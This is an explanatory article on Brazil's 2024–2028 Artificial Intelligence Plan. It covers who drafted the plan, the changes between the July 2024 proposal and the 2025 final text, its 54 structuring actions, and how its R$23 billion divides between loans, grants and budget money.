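# The Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan, 2024–2028: who drafted it, what it funds and what has been done

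## Brazil's earlier AI strategy and Lula's request for a new plan

The Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan (Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial, or PBIA), titled "AI for the Good of All", is the federal government's programme for artificial intelligence from 2024 to 2028. The government expects R$23.03 billion, about US$4 billion, from public and private sources for the plan's projects in computing, Portuguese-language models, training, public services and business. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva asked for the plan in March 2024 and received a proposal that July. The final text followed in June 2025.

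### The strategy of 2021

Brazil already had an AI strategy when Lula requested a new plan. The Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MCTI) had adopted the Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial (EBIA) in 2021, under President Jair Bolsonaro. Digital Watch's *Brazil adopts AI strategy* lists its six objectives: to help develop ethical principles for AI, sustain investment in research, remove barriers to innovation, train professionals, stimulate Brazilian AI in an international environment, and get public bodies, companies and research centres to cooperate. The ministry grouped the planned actions under nine headings, including legislation and governance, the workforce, industry, government services and public safety.

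*Brazil's Artificial Intelligence Plan (PBIA) of 2024* (Johansson Neto, Farias da Costa and Gaspar, 2024) traces early criticism of the strategy to two 2021 publications, one by Curzi and Gaspar and one by Magrani. Gaspar also co-wrote the 2024 article, so this summary comes partly from one of the critics. They objected that the strategy turned its themes into actions only in very general terms, left unclear who would govern the work, and set no deadlines, goals or measurable indicators for judging its success. They also said it paid too little attention to transparency and explainability, meaning whether people can find out how an AI system reached a result. The objectives, as Digital Watch gives them, illustrate the complaint about generality, since none includes a sum or a date.

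The MCTI began revising the EBIA in late 2023. In March 2024 the minister, Luciana Santos, said the revision was under way and a new plan would include targets, objectives and deadlines (Correio Braziliense, 2024). The critics had found these missing from the EBIA.

Congress was separately considering Bill 2338/2023, which would regulate AI. The bill would set duties for those who provide and operate AI systems, and provide for algorithmic impact assessments and a supervisory authority that would also update the EBIA. The plan, by contrast, is a spending and policy programme and imposes no legal duties. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. It was still a bill in February 2026, when Nazareno, Garnitskiy and Lima (2026), consultants to the Chamber, discussed what it would mean for employment.

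The plan reflects this division, at least in its wording. Its fifth area of work was called "Regulation and Governance of AI" in the draft of 23 July 2024 and was later renamed "Support for the Regulatory and Governance Process".

### The institutions

Lula gave the task to the National Council for Science and Technology (Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia, or CCT), which advises the President and is chaired by him. The final text of the plan, MCTI and CGEE's *AI for the Good of All* (2025), lists the council's members. Seventeen, nearly half, are ministers or hold equivalent rank. Ten represent scientific and educational bodies, such as the Brazilian Academy of Sciences, the associations of university rectors and the graduate students' association. Another eight sit as "producers and users of science and technology", among them Rafael Lucchesi of the National Confederation of Industry.

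Lula's government had reinstalled the council at a session in July 2023. According to the MCTI minutes, the ministry's executive secretary, Luis Fernandes, described the event as turning a dark page after years of science denial and collapsing federal investment.

The MCTI coordinates the plan, and the Center for Strategic Studies and Management (CGEE) provided technical support for drafting it. CGEE (2024) describes the center as a "social organisation" supervised by the ministry. In Brazil, that term means a private nonprofit that works for the state under a management contract.

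Much of the public money comes from the National Fund for Scientific and Technological Development (FNDCT), the main federal fund for research and innovation. According to Marques and Schmidt (2024), in *Pensamento coletivo*, levies and taxes on companies in 14 segments of the economy finance the fund. Some of the money goes out as grants, which official tables call "non-reimbursable", and about half as loans to innovative companies. Finep, a federal agency, makes grants from the fund. It also runs the credit side, according to a letter to the government from the country's two leading scientific societies (SBPC and ABC, 2025). Companies have to repay the loans, which matters when interpreting the plan's total.

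A 2021 law barred the government from freezing money in the FNDCT, but about R$18.9 billion in the fund was unspent at the end of 2023 because the budget laws had not authorised its use.

### The meeting of 7 March 2024

Lula chaired the CCT meeting at the Palácio do Planalto, the presidential office in Brasília, and AI was the main subject. According to the minutes of the Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia (2024), Santos opened by saying that Brazil ranked 13th in the world in scientific output but 49th in innovation. She said the country had 110 centres doing AI research and that the aim was for it to produce AI.

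Three invited academics spoke next. Virgílio Almeida, a computer scientist, distinguished AI meant to surpass people from AI meant to complement them, and said Brazil's goal was the second. He thought the country lacked strategic coordination and regulation. Roseli Fígaro spoke about the labour and raw materials behind the technology, including the workers who label data and the tin ore taken from Yanomami land in the Amazon. She wanted global rules in which the countries of the South, which supply much of the data, labour and minerals, would have a part. Laura Schertel spoke about automated decisions whose risks remain largely unknown and argued that the era of private regulation had ended. Lucchesi, speaking for industry, asked for a bolder national project.

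Late in the meeting, Lula asked the council to define a concrete AI policy, settle what Brazil wanted to do with AI and consider how it would affect the population. He said Brazil should take the lead in the discussion and not just accept what other countries dictated. He also said that people had been urging him to set up an AI working group attached to the Presidency, and that he would give the CCT the chance to deal with the subject. He promised the money and said he would create the policy if the council proposed it.

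Lula's best-known line from that day appears in press reports but not in the minutes, which the council's secretary signed only a year later. The news site Jornal da Chapada, carrying a story from Metrópoles, quotes him asking for a "feasible" and "executable" proposal that Brazil could show the world as "a genuinely Guarani artificial intelligence policy". He added, "It can be Yanomami, but an intelligence of our own."

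The Guarani and the Yanomami are Indigenous peoples, and Lula used their names to mean "Brazilian". He treated the two names as interchangeable and ended with "our own", which suggests that he wanted a policy made in Brazil, not technology designed by or for Indigenous communities. Silveira (2024), a professor at the Federal University of ABC and a member of Brazil's Internet Steering Committee, thought the phrase also showed that Lula saw AI as carrying the worldview of the society that builds it. On this view, a country without its own systems takes in other people's assumptions along with their software.

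Alongside his praise, Silveira complained that Lula had not mentioned the public data that Brazil was handing to foreign companies. SouGov, the chat service for federal employees, sent their conversations to the United States, where they were used to help train IBM's Watson. This practice had continued from Bolsonaro's government into Lula's. He added that more than 70% of Brazilian universities had moved their e-mail and file storage to Google and Microsoft. In his view, sovereignty would have to begin with ending these transfers.

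The plan's final text describes the request in milder terms. MCTI and CGEE write that Lula stressed technology that would improve Brazilians' lives, follow ethical and non-discriminatory principles and serve "as an example to the world".

### What Lula wanted from the plan

Lula raised the subject several times between March and July 2024 for much the same reasons, most often independence from foreign technology. In April he challenged Brazilians to present an AI project so that the country would not "have to copy from another country" the important things it needed. Correio Braziliense reported that he hoped to take the result to the United Nations General Assembly in September. In July he again stressed technological sovereignty as a way to rely less on large global firms, according to La Nación's *Brasil prevé invertir USD 4.000 millones en plan de inteligencia artificial*.

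Four months before the March meeting, the Academia Brasileira de Ciências had already warned in *Recomendações para o avanço da inteligência artificial no Brasil* (2023) against Brazil becoming merely a user of foreign AI. The plan took up this concern by making technological and data sovereignty one of its premises, and Santos writes in her foreword that Brazil should not be "just a passive consumer of technologies developed elsewhere".

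Lula told the council in March that Pedro Sánchez, the Spanish prime minister, had suggested building an AI in Portuguese and Spanish together. At the same meeting, the health minister, Nísia Trindade, worried that systems drawing mainly on the standards of the Northern Hemisphere would give prejudiced interpretations of the world. The plan addresses both points in one of its four stated aims, which is to develop large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, in Portuguese and from national data.

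Lula criticized his own administration's handling of data. *Governo mira a independência tecnológica com o Plano Nacional de Inteligência Artificial*, a notice from Serpro, the federal data-processing company, reports him saying in July that the government possibly held the most important database the country had ever had, but that each agency kept its part to itself. "Our artificial intelligence begins there," he said, and he wanted all the data compiled and "at the disposal of Brazilian society". The plan's main response is a sovereign cloud, meaning government data storage and computing run only by Brazilian public bodies or companies.

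That leaves open who decides what happens to a citizen's data once the agencies share it. Renato Janine Ribeiro, of the Brazilian Society for the Advancement of Science, had raised the matter a week earlier, according to the July minutes of the Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia (2024). He cited Estonia, where he said each citizen decides how to share their own data. Lula spoke about access for society as a whole, and the plan's principles include both privacy and data sovereignty.

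His argument about jobs had the widest appeal. According to an industry ministry account reprinted by MundoCoop, he said in July, "We want to make artificial intelligence a source that generates employment," and spoke of preparing "millions and millions of young people". The plan devotes a whole area of work to training, and MCTI and CGEE write in it that AI systems should "complement, expand, and enhance human capabilities, not replace them", which is close to what Almeida had told the council. Training did become less prominent in the final text, however. Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia's *IA para o Bem de Todos* (2024), the slides for the council's last meeting before the handover, lists large-scale training as one of five aims. The introduction to the final text lists only four aims and leaves out training.

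Lula also wanted developing countries to have a say in how AI is governed. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had asked him in 2023 to mobilise the Global South for the debate on AI, according to the Brazilian government's *Brasil launches a USD 4 billion plan for AI* (2024). In June 2024, at the G7 summit in Italy, Lula called for international governance of AI "in which all states have a seat", as Verdélio (2024) reported for the state news agency. Brazil held the G20 presidency that year and had put AI on the group's agenda.

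The draft was least developed on international cooperation. At the council's meeting of 23 July, Ambassador Laudemar Aguiar of the foreign ministry said that such cooperation, especially with Latin America and the Caribbean, was not very apparent in it. Another member, Jorge Audy, noted that it named only Spain and China as partners and suggested adding others or naming none. The final text includes global leadership among its aims, with "international sharing of capabilities", but a national spending programme can do little to give other countries a place in international decision-making.

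### The handover, 29–30 July 2024

The full council met on 29 July and approved the text. The slides for that meeting label it a "Proposta" (proposal) and mark the sums from the federal budget as awaiting confirmation in each year's budget.

Lula received the plan the next day in Brasília, before an audience of 1,200, at the opening of the 5th National Conference on Science, Technology and Innovation. The conference, the first in 14 years, ran until 1 August. It was held to collect recommendations for a ten-year national science plan and had no decision-making power. Lula called the document, "created by Brazilian scientists", a milestone and said that Brazil "needs to learn how to soar".

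Lula received the plan as a proposal, although news coverage described a launch. He pledged to present it to his ministers the following week and to "make decisions to make it happen". Jornal da Chapada had reported beforehand that he would sign a decree with the policy's guidelines at the ceremony, but the accounts of the day by the government, Serpro, and Marques and Schmidt do not mention a decree.

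Serpro called the text that the council had approved "final", but this was premature. Almost eleven months later, the National Laboratory for Scientific Computing (LNCC), the institute in Petrópolis that is to house the plan's supercomputer, announced the release of the definitive document in *Final Version* (2025), dated 16 June. MCTI and CGEE state in a footnote to that document that they will regularly update its two annexes, which contain the plan's actions.

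## Who drafted the plan, March to July 2024

Officials at the MCTI drafted the plan with a small team from the CGEE. Lula had asked the CCT for a policy, and the council sent in proposals, held two working meetings and approved the text. The final version, MCTI's *Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan* (2025), credits the council with "strategic guidance" and a central role in the plan's conception. Under the drafting rules, however, the ministry prepared the proposal and then took it to the council.

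### The working group and its staff

Santos set up the drafting group on 7 June 2024, three months after Lula's request, to give her "operational support" in presenting a plan to the CCT. MCTI (2024) published her Ordinance 8,251, which created the group, in the official gazette on 10 June. The group had four members, all from her ministry. They could invite other public bodies, private organisations and specialists as non-voting advisers. The group's final report was due on 29 July, the day the full council met.

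That left about seven weeks. The ministry says the whole process took four months, so the work must have begun before the group formally existed.

Luis Manuel Rebelo Fernandes, the ministry's executive secretary, coordinated the group. Henrique de Oliveira Miguel headed the secretariat for digital transformation. Denise Aparecida Carvalho linked the two bodies, as head of the CCT's advisory office and the council's executive secretary. The fourth member, Renata Vicentini Mielli, was a special adviser to Santos and coordinated the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, where government, business, academics and civil society have seats.

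Caetano Christophe Rosado Penna, Caroline Nascimento Pereira and Isabela Quadros Dantas Barros, all from the CGEE, gave technical support. Penna was the supervising director, and Pereira led the project.

The ministry's own technical team had eight members: Eliana Cardoso Emediato de Azambuja, Daniel Silva Boson, Guilherme de Paula Côrrea, André Rafael Costa e Silva, Everton Goursand de Freitas, Rubens Caetano Barbosa de Souza, Hamilton José Mendes da Silva and Cristina Akemi Shimoda Uechi. The final text does not attribute chapters to individuals.

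Azambuja, the ministry's general coordinator for digital transformation, said at an event in February 2025 that people associate AI with fake news and lost jobs, so the drafters had tried to think about how it could solve major national problems (Serpro, *IA em Ação promove debate sobre o Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*). In October 2025, Fernandes told senators that the plan included small projects with immediate benefits partly to address public fears about the technology (transcript in Senado Federal, *27ª Reunião da Comissão de Ciência, Tecnologia, Inovação e Informática*, 2025).

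### Who took part

The ministry lists several participants from outside the group: the monitoring secretariat of the Civil House (the President's chief-of-staff office), the ministries of industry, management, justice and foreign affairs, the CGEE, the National Confederation of Industry (CNI) and unnamed "academics". The final text has a separate list of 15 institutions, most of them public, including the development bank BNDES, Finep, the oil company Petrobras, the agricultural research company Embrapa, and the two state data companies, Serpro and Dataprev. The CNI and the "S System", a network of training and support services tied to business associations, represent industry. Neither list includes a trade union, a consumer group or a digital rights organisation.

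The consultation went beyond those lists. According to the Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia slides of 29 July, council members submitted 38 documents with more than 300 proposals. Six workshops drew 300 participants, including specialists, companies, civil society, regulators and public IT bodies. The organisers wrote a summary of each workshop and held more than 30 separate meetings with public and private institutions. In all, they counted 117 institutions. In a later ministry presentation, *Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*, Valadares repeats the workshop figures and calls the process "highly participatory and inclusive".

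The figures show that many organisations attended. They are weaker evidence that those organisations influenced the plan, because the slides do not show how many of the 117 institutions were companies, public bodies or civil society groups, or which of the 300 proposals were included in the plan.

The ministry had also consulted civil society, companies and AI research centres in meetings that began in December 2023. Serpro described those meetings as part of the work on the EBIA, the older strategy, so they should not be counted as consultations on the new plan.

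Lula told social movements about the plan on 19 July, ten days before the CCT approved it. Kelli Mafort of the Presidency's general secretariat told the CCT that he had spoken of it with great enthusiasm to unions, Indigenous communities and quilombolas (members of communities founded by people who escaped slavery). The minutes do not record what those groups thought of it.

The drafters had planned a permanent digital platform for public discussions, consultations and decisions about AI. On 29 July it still had no source of funding. The final text promises "social participation platforms" in its description of the training axis, but none of the 54 structuring actions, the plan's medium- and long-term measures, would create one.

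Fernandes told the senators that the drafters had wanted to include companies' investment plans, but that companies "resisted" disclosing the amount. He said this was why public money makes up most of the plan's total.

### What the scientific societies had proposed

Two scientific bodies had published their own proposals. The Academia Brasileira de Ciências issued its report in November 2023. The report covers the workforce Brazil would need, then uses of AI in health, education, the environment and energy, and finally risks and recommendations. Virgílio Almeida, who coordinated it, was one of the three academics who addressed Lula and the council in March 2024.

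The plan cites the Academy's report three times, on the need to retrain workers, on Brazilians' poor access to good schooling and on the finding that 68% of students lack basic knowledge of mathematics. The citations show that the drafters drew on the Academy's diagnosis, but not that any particular measure came from its recommendations.

The two documents overlap on where to use AI. The plan has immediate projects in health, education and the environment, but none in energy, where it mainly covers supplying data centres with renewable power.

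The Brazilian Computer Society published its own 15-page plan, *Plano de Inteligência Artificial da Sociedade Brasileira de Computação* (Paes, Silva and colleagues, 2024). Its nine authors worked at nine different universities and institutes, from Amazonas to São Paulo. The document discusses training straight after the context and objective. In the government's plan, training is the second axis and receives 5% of the money. The government's plan does not list the society's document in its references, and the society has no seat of its own on the CCT, so there is no documented link between the two texts.

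The Academy's representative on the council, Jailson Bittencourt de Andrade, told members in July that Brazil needed a network of advanced computing as well as large central machines such as Santos Dumont, the LNCC's existing supercomputer. The 29 July version of the plan provided for both, setting aside R$1.8 billion for the main supercomputer, R$125 million for five regional centres and R$52.4 million for high-speed links.

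### The meeting of 23 July 2024

Santos presented the latest draft to the Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia on 23 July, six days before the vote. Lula was absent. Vice-President Geraldo Alckmin attended as industry minister, and most other ministries sent deputies or officials. The minutes are the best guide to who took part, because the membership list in the final plan dates from 2025. It names Alexandre Padilha as health minister, for example, although Nísia Trindade held the post in 2024. The minutes summarise each speaker's remarks in a few lines, and Carvalho did not sign them until March 2025.

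The draft contained 62 structuring actions. Six days later the drafters had funding for 54 and listed another eight as "awaiting definition of a budget source".

| Axis | Draft, 23 July | Funded, 29 July | Awaiting money, 29 July |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Infrastructure and development | 15 | 13 | 3 |
| 2. Training | 14 | 8 | 4 |
| 3. Public services | 14 | 19 | 0 |
| 4. Business innovation | 12 | 9 | 1 |
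| 5. Regulation and governance | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 62 | 54 | 8 |

The totals match, but besides setting eight actions aside, the drafters changed how many each axis had. Public services gained five actions in less than a week, while training, business and regulation each lost two, even counting the unfunded ones. In the regulation axis, the draft had highlighted regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision, but no structuring action in the later version provides for them. Fernandes told the Senate that the plan did not try to define regulation because Congress was dealing with it, which may explain the change.

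He also said that what stayed in the plan depended on funding. The Civil House had asked the drafters to include only confirmed sources of funding, and he said they had complied. However, the federal budget money was not fully confirmed, because it still depended on each year's budget.

The final text keeps the 54 funded actions and drops the other eight. Four of those eight belonged to the training axis. They were the participation platform, AI courses in technical schools, training for women and vulnerable groups, and retraining for people whose jobs automation had affected. Omitting the retraining was awkward because Lula had promoted the plan as a source of employment. The other four were a research centre applying AI and data science to Amazonian biodiversity, new regional research centres, an AI centre for farming, and a centre to monitor sustainable AI. The final text's list of abbreviations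 still includes the last centre's acronym, CMPIAS.

#### The objections

Most speakers praised the draft. Emmanuel Tourinho, who represented the heads of the federal universities, found it admirable that so many people had built it in so little time. Several members still asked for changes, and the council accepted written comments until noon on 25 July.

The foreign ministry's complaint about international cooperation seems to have had the clearest result. Sandra Goulart Almeida, of the Federal University of Minas Gerais, also stressed the need for such cooperation. The version of 29 July included R$100 million for 100 joint research projects with Latin America, the Caribbean and Africa, and R$50 million for sharing Brazilian computing infrastructure with developing countries. The minutes do not list the earlier draft's individual actions, so these two may already have been in it. Both remain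 in the final text. It names no partner countries for them, which was one of the two solutions Jorge Audy, of the community universities' association, had proposed.

Audy had less success with the fourth axis. He proposed renaming it "Artificial Intelligence for Innovation" because the existing name reinforced the mistaken idea that only companies innovate. Goulart Almeida made the same point. The final plan still calls the axis "AI for Business Innovation" and gives it almost 60% of the money. Audy also wanted the plan to go beyond New Brazil Industry, the government's industrial policy, but the final text still singles out that policy in its premises.

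Tourinho said that the people whose labour makes AI possible were facing more precarious work as the technology advanced, and that the plan had to take them into account. Roseli Fígaro had told the council much the same in March. The final text includes "the protection of work and workers" in its central objective, but none of its actions deals with the pay or conditions of people who label data or check the output of AI systems. The labour ministry had no seat on the council. The ministry's proposal, a platform to match job seekers with vacancies, was among the immediate projects that had no funding on 29 July. The final text still lists "work and employment" as an area for immediate projects but has no project under it.

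Hugo Torres do Val, speaking for the planning ministry, asked for realistic actions and goals with budget details. The drafters met this request within a week, at least on paper. The 29 July slides give a cost and a funding source for every structuring action, and a target or deadline for most. The Portuguese-language model, for instance, had a budget of R$1.1 billion and was due within 12 months.

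The ministry then left these details out of the final text. MCTI states there that each action has a goal with "specific and measurable objectives with defined deadlines", but the annex gives only a description, a challenge and the expected impacts, with no cost or deadline for any structuring action. A reader of the 2025 edition alone would have trouble judging whether a measure was late or over budget. Critics had made the same complaint about the EBIA.

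Torres do Val and Audy both disliked the term "pilot actions" for the short-term projects. At their request, the drafters renamed the projects "immediate impact actions", and the new name lasted.

The last dispute was over who would run the plan. The draft proposed a superior council, an executive committee and thematic chambers. Leandro Rosa dos Santos, a member representing producers and users of science, thought the CCT could serve as the superior council and warned against creating a separate council for each technology. Hideraldo Luiz de Almeida, of an institute for smart and sustainable cities, said a single thematic chamber would be enough.

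The drafters kept all three tiers in the version of 29 July. By 2025 the ministry had abandoned them and given coordination to the Interministerial Committee for Digital Transformation, which advises the President on digital policy in general. This avoided creating a council for AI alone, though Santos had suggested giving the job to the CCT. Under the three-tier design, business, academia and civil society would have had seats on the superior council and the executive committee, but according to the final text, the interministerial committee is made up of federal representatives.

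## What the plan contains and where the R$23 billion comes from

The plan has two groups of measures. Immediate impact actions are small projects that each apply existing AI tools to one problem, ideally with results within a year. They account for 1.9% of the money, and the rest goes to the 54 longer-term structuring actions.

### The immediate impact actions

The first project on the list, the "spoken health record", would transcribe remote consultations in SUS, Brazil's public health system. According to the July 2024 slides of the Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia, the health ministry budgeted R$2.5 million for it and expected to have it in use within a year. The agriculture ministry planned an R$85 million chatbot to give 1.5 million farmers weather, climate and land data. The education ministry had R$20 million for software to reduce dropout by tracking school attendance.

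Other projects belonged to companies. Finep's loan of R$92.5 million to Take Blip, for corporate chatbots already in commercial use, was larger than the combined budgets of the health ministry's seven projects (R$85.8 million). In the final text, MCTI and CGEE list ten of the projects as "ongoing" with Finep's support, so these were already under way when the plan adopted them.

The July 2024 proposal had 31 projects with funding and ten without. The English edition of 2025 lists 27 because it leaves out four projects of the state bank Caixa, including one that bought a commercial coding assistant for the bank's programmers. It still gives the total as R$435.04 million, but the July budgets add up to that only with Caixa's roughly R$126 million, and come to about R$309 million without it.

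*Análise da relação entre o Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial* (2025), by ITS Rio, a technology policy institute in Rio de Janeiro, counts 37 projects in the same annex. These are the 27 plus the ten that had lacked funding, including the labour ministry's job-matching platform.

### The structuring actions

The final text keeps the July 2024 division of the money unchanged:

| Use, 2024–2028 | Amount | Share |
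| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate impact actions | R$435.04 million | 2% |
| Axis 1: Infrastructure and AI development | R$5.79 billion | 25% |
| Axis 2: Training | R$1.15 billion | 5% |
| Axis 3: Public services | R$1.76 billion | 8% |
| Axis 4: Business innovation | R$13.79 billion | 60% |
| Axis 5: Regulation and governance | R$103.25 million | 0.4% |
| Total | R$23.03 billion | 100% |

Eight of the 54 actions account for most of the money or for the plan's best-known promises. The July 2024 proposal gave these details for them:

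| Action | Amount | Funding | Target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Supercomputer | R$1.8 billion | FNDCT grants, Petrobras, São Paulo's research foundation | Among the world's five most powerful within 5 years |
| 8. National software stack | R$292.5 million | FNDCT grants, companies | Complete in 12 months |
| 9. Language models in Portuguese | R$1.1 billion | FNDCT grants and loans, companies | A "robust" model in 12 months |
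| 22. Government AI platform | R$25 million | Management ministry | Running at large scale by 2026 |
| 27. Sovereign cloud | R$1 billion | Serpro and Dataprev | Classified data moved by 2027 |
| 41. National data centers | R$2.3 billion | BNDES and FNDCT loans | Left to BNDES and Finep |
| 48. AI for the industrial policy's missions | R$9.1 billion | BNDES and FNDCT loans | At least 500 projects by 2028 |
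| 51. Center for algorithmic transparency | R$40 million | FNDCT grants | Open within 120 days |

The plan aims to place the supercomputer in the top five of the TOP500, a ranking of the world's most powerful machines. MCTI and CGEE put the combined capacity of Brazil's public network of supercomputing centers at about 6.2 petaflops, or 6.2 quadrillion calculations per second, and consider the country's existing infrastructure insufficient for developing large AI models. The supercomputer's rank also depends on what other countries buy, so the government could spend the whole R$1.8 billion and still miss the target. By August 2026, the government estimated that the purchase would cost only about R$1 billion, according to Lusa's *Brazil* (2026).

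The proposal promised a complete national software stack (the programs between the chips and the finished application) within a year, which is very little time for so much software. The final text adds that the stack should work with existing free software, which is more realistic than replacing everything.

Action 9 would pay for cleaning and organising Brazilian datasets and for the language models trained on them. The proposal did not define the word "robust" in its target, so almost any working model could meet it.

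Two actions, the AI platform and the sovereign cloud, concern the government's own systems. The platform would give federal agencies a shared place to develop, train and run models. The cloud's target with a deadline covers only data with an official secrecy classification, which is much narrower than Lula's wish to bring all the government's data together. Silveira had criticised transfers of ordinary public data to foreign companies, and meeting the target would not by itself end them.

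The data centers in Action 41 would run on renewable energy, with priority for the North and Northeast. "National" seems to refer to their location and suppliers, since the description does not require Brazilian owners. The center for algorithmic transparency would be a research body that studies the risks, security and reliability of AI systems. The plan gives it no power to inspect them or punish anyone.

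### Loans, grants and the federal budget

The July 2024 slides also break down the total by source. The shares below are calculated from those amounts, which add up to slightly more than R$23.03 billion because of rounding.

| Source | Amount | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credit (FNDCT/Finep, BNDES and others) | R$12.72 billion | 55% |
| FNDCT grants | R$5.57 billion | 24% |
| Federal budget, excluding FNDCT grants | R$2.90 billion | 13% |
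| Private sector | R$1.06 billion | 5% |
| State companies | R$0.43 billion | 2% |
| Other | R$0.36 billion | 2% |

More than half of the plan is therefore credit. Action 48 alone, at R$9.1 billion, is about 40% of the total. Together, Action 48 and the data centers account for R$11.4 billion, or half the plan and roughly nine-tenths of its credit. MCTI assigns no grants to either action in an April 2025 table that compares each action's planned amount with its FNDCT grant.

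Action 48 would finance AI projects in companies under the 2024 industrial policy, New Brazil Industry. The policy has six "missions": farming, health, infrastructure, the digital transformation of industry, the energy transition and defence. The action would support at least 500 projects, with an average of at most about R$18 million each.

The R$12.72 billion in loans is closer to a lending forecast than to a budget. The amount lent will depend largely on companies' demand, and applicants must also satisfy the lender. Unlike a grant, a loan has to be repaid, and if it is, the lasting cost to the state is any subsidy in the interest rate. Reuters' *Brazil proposes $4 billion AI investment plan* presented the full R$23 billion as a government investment plan, as the government itself does.

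The government would give away or directly spend R$8.47 billion, or 37% of the total, through FNDCT grants and still unconfirmed sums from the federal budget.

This affects how Brazil compares with other countries. The same slides list public investment of R$14 billion for France up to 2030, R$18 billion for the United Kingdom over ten years and R$29 billion for Germany over seven. Brazil's R$23 billion over five years exceeds the first two, but its R$8.47 billion in grants and budget money is below all three. Both comparisons are rough because the slides do not show how much of the foreign money is credit.

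Under the proposal, Serpro and Dataprev, both state companies, would pay R$1 billion for the sovereign cloud, but the table by source attributes only R$0.43 billion to state companies in total. Some of the cloud's money must be listed under another heading, perhaps the federal budget.

#### Existing money under a new name

The final text describes Action 48 as the "targeting of resources" from Plano Mais Produção and Mais Inovação, two industrial policy programmes that predate the plan. The government had announced R$106 billion for industry by July 2023, Brasil de Fato reported. BNDES later put its own part of Plano Mais Produção at R$250 billion through 2026, according to a bank notice cited by Johansson Neto and colleagues. Action 48 reserves part of that lending for AI, and nothing in its description suggests additional money.

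At least R$9.1 billion of the R$23 billion would come through credit lines that already existed. The figure is probably higher because of the ongoing Finep projects, but the published tables do not separate new money from old.

BNDES also defines AI lending broadly. Viana (2025), in *BNDES e o Fomento ao Ecossistema de IA*, counts the bank's AI loans from January 2023, a year and a half before the plan, and includes projects that use AI "to some extent" in production or in the final product. If the bank applies the same definition to Action 48, a factory could count towards the target of 500 projects even if AI is a minor part of its investment.

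The grants are harder to classify. According to Valadares, the ministry placed some actions in existing FNDCT programmes and created a new AI programme for others. In the April 2025 table, about R$785 million of roughly R$5.8 billion in planned grants would go through the fund's programmes for research infrastructure, talent and climate change. Most of the rest is listed under AI. The AI grants are a new use of the money, but the fund would have had the income anyway.

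#### The case for credit

The government's argument starts with the low share of companies that use AI, which MCTI and CGEE put at 13%. They also say that Brazil has 168 data centers, compared with more than 5,000 in the United States. They expect AI to raise industrial productivity and want Brazil to have its own suppliers, which they say are at a tax disadvantage to foreign competitors.

Lending is a reasonable way to pay for much of this. A manufacturer that saves money through AI can repay a loan, and the lender can then lend the money again. A research supercomputer or a public dataset has no comparable income, and the plan mostly funds these with grants. There was also demand for credit. Valadares reported that Finep and the FNDCT had paid out R$5.7 billion in credit for AI projects by August 2025.

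Loans don't suit many AI companies. Viana (2026), in *BNDES e o Fomento ao Ecossistema de IA*, writes that the Mais Inovação programme suits more mature companies. He sees little potential for credit among developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build applications. Their main difficulty is getting computing power, and he suggests that BNDES consider buying shares in them instead. Many software companies are too small for the bank's usual loans and have no property to offer as security. Even data centers are difficult to finance, because they are expensive and use mostly imported equipment.

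So the plan's largest source of money is poorly suited to one of its main aims, independence in AI models. The plan also offers some alternatives, including grants for language models and a R$400 million investment fund for startups (Action 43), but that fund is less than a twentieth the size of Action 48.

### What changed between July 2024 and June 2025

The English edition of the final text leaves out the table by source as well as the costs and deadlines of individual actions.

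Some of the July targets that disappeared were vague, and others were extremely ambitious. They included raising the share of Brazilians who say they understand AI well to 85% within two years, training 115,000 federal employees, a fifth of the total, by 2026, and building within a year a system that could predict extreme weather up to 12 months ahead.

In July 2024, Petrobras and São Paulo's research foundation were to share the cost of the supercomputer, but the April 2025 table lists all R$1.8 billion as FNDCT grants. The same table lists 17 of the 19 public service actions as "under review".

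The ministry had revised that axis by August 2025. Valadares's slides list 13 actions for it, worth R$1.96 billion, which raises the plan's total to R$23.23 billion. The slides still refer to 54 structuring actions, though the five axes now add up to 48, and their table of funding sources still gives a total of R$23.03 billion.

### How far the money supports AI sovereignty

Lula wanted a plan mainly for the sake of independence, so in December 2024 Johansson Neto and colleagues assessed whether the spending served that aim. They used a framework by Luca Belli, who defines AI sovereignty as a country's ability to understand and develop AI systems while keeping control over them. Belli says this requires eight things: data governance, algorithmic governance, computing capacity, internet connectivity, electricity, a digitally literate population, cybersecurity and suitable regulation.

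The researchers assigned each of the 54 actions to the element closest to its main purpose, then added up the money.

| Element | Amount | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithms | R$11.3 billion | 46% |
| Data | R$4.8 billion | 20% |
| Computing capacity | R$4.8 billion | 20% |
| Education | R$2.8 billion | 11% |
| Electricity | R$500 million | 2% |
| Cybersecurity | R$185 million | 1% |
| Connectivity | None | 0% |
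| Regulation | None | 0% |

They were least worried about electricity, because Brazil already produces more than it needs, largely from renewable sources. They questioned whether the money for cybersecurity was enough, particularly as the government had adopted a national cybersecurity policy in 2023. They also doubted that spending on algorithms could do much by itself to reduce Brazil's dependence, since most of the money would probably go to established industries that also need computing power, connectivity and security.

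That doubt is well founded, because Action 48 makes up R$9.1 billion of the R$11.3 billion for algorithms. Without it, algorithms would get about 14% of the money, while data and computing would get about 31% each. The study's largest category is mainly a credit line for industry, and a company could use a loan from it to install a foreign model.

The six amounts add up to about R$24.4 billion, but the study gives the structuring actions only R$22.5 billion, so there may be some double counting. The study also lists the supercomputer as the largest computing item and the R$1 billion cloud as the largest data item, so the R$2.3 billion in data centers does not clearly fit in either category.

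Allowing only one element per action also hides smaller contributions. For example, the table shows no money for regulation, although the plan includes guides to responsible AI and a transparency center. The researchers also acknowledge that the amount of money is an imperfect guide to importance, because different kinds of action have different costs.

### Governance, safety and the cost of regulation

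The fifth axis receives R$103.25 million, less than 0.5% of the plan. The transparency center gets R$40 million of that, and the rest pays for the guides, an observatory that collects statistics on AI, and two networks of experts. Some related work is funded under public services, including R$41 million for privacy and information security and R$72 million for defending government systems with AI. The total is still below 1% of the plan when these two amounts are included.

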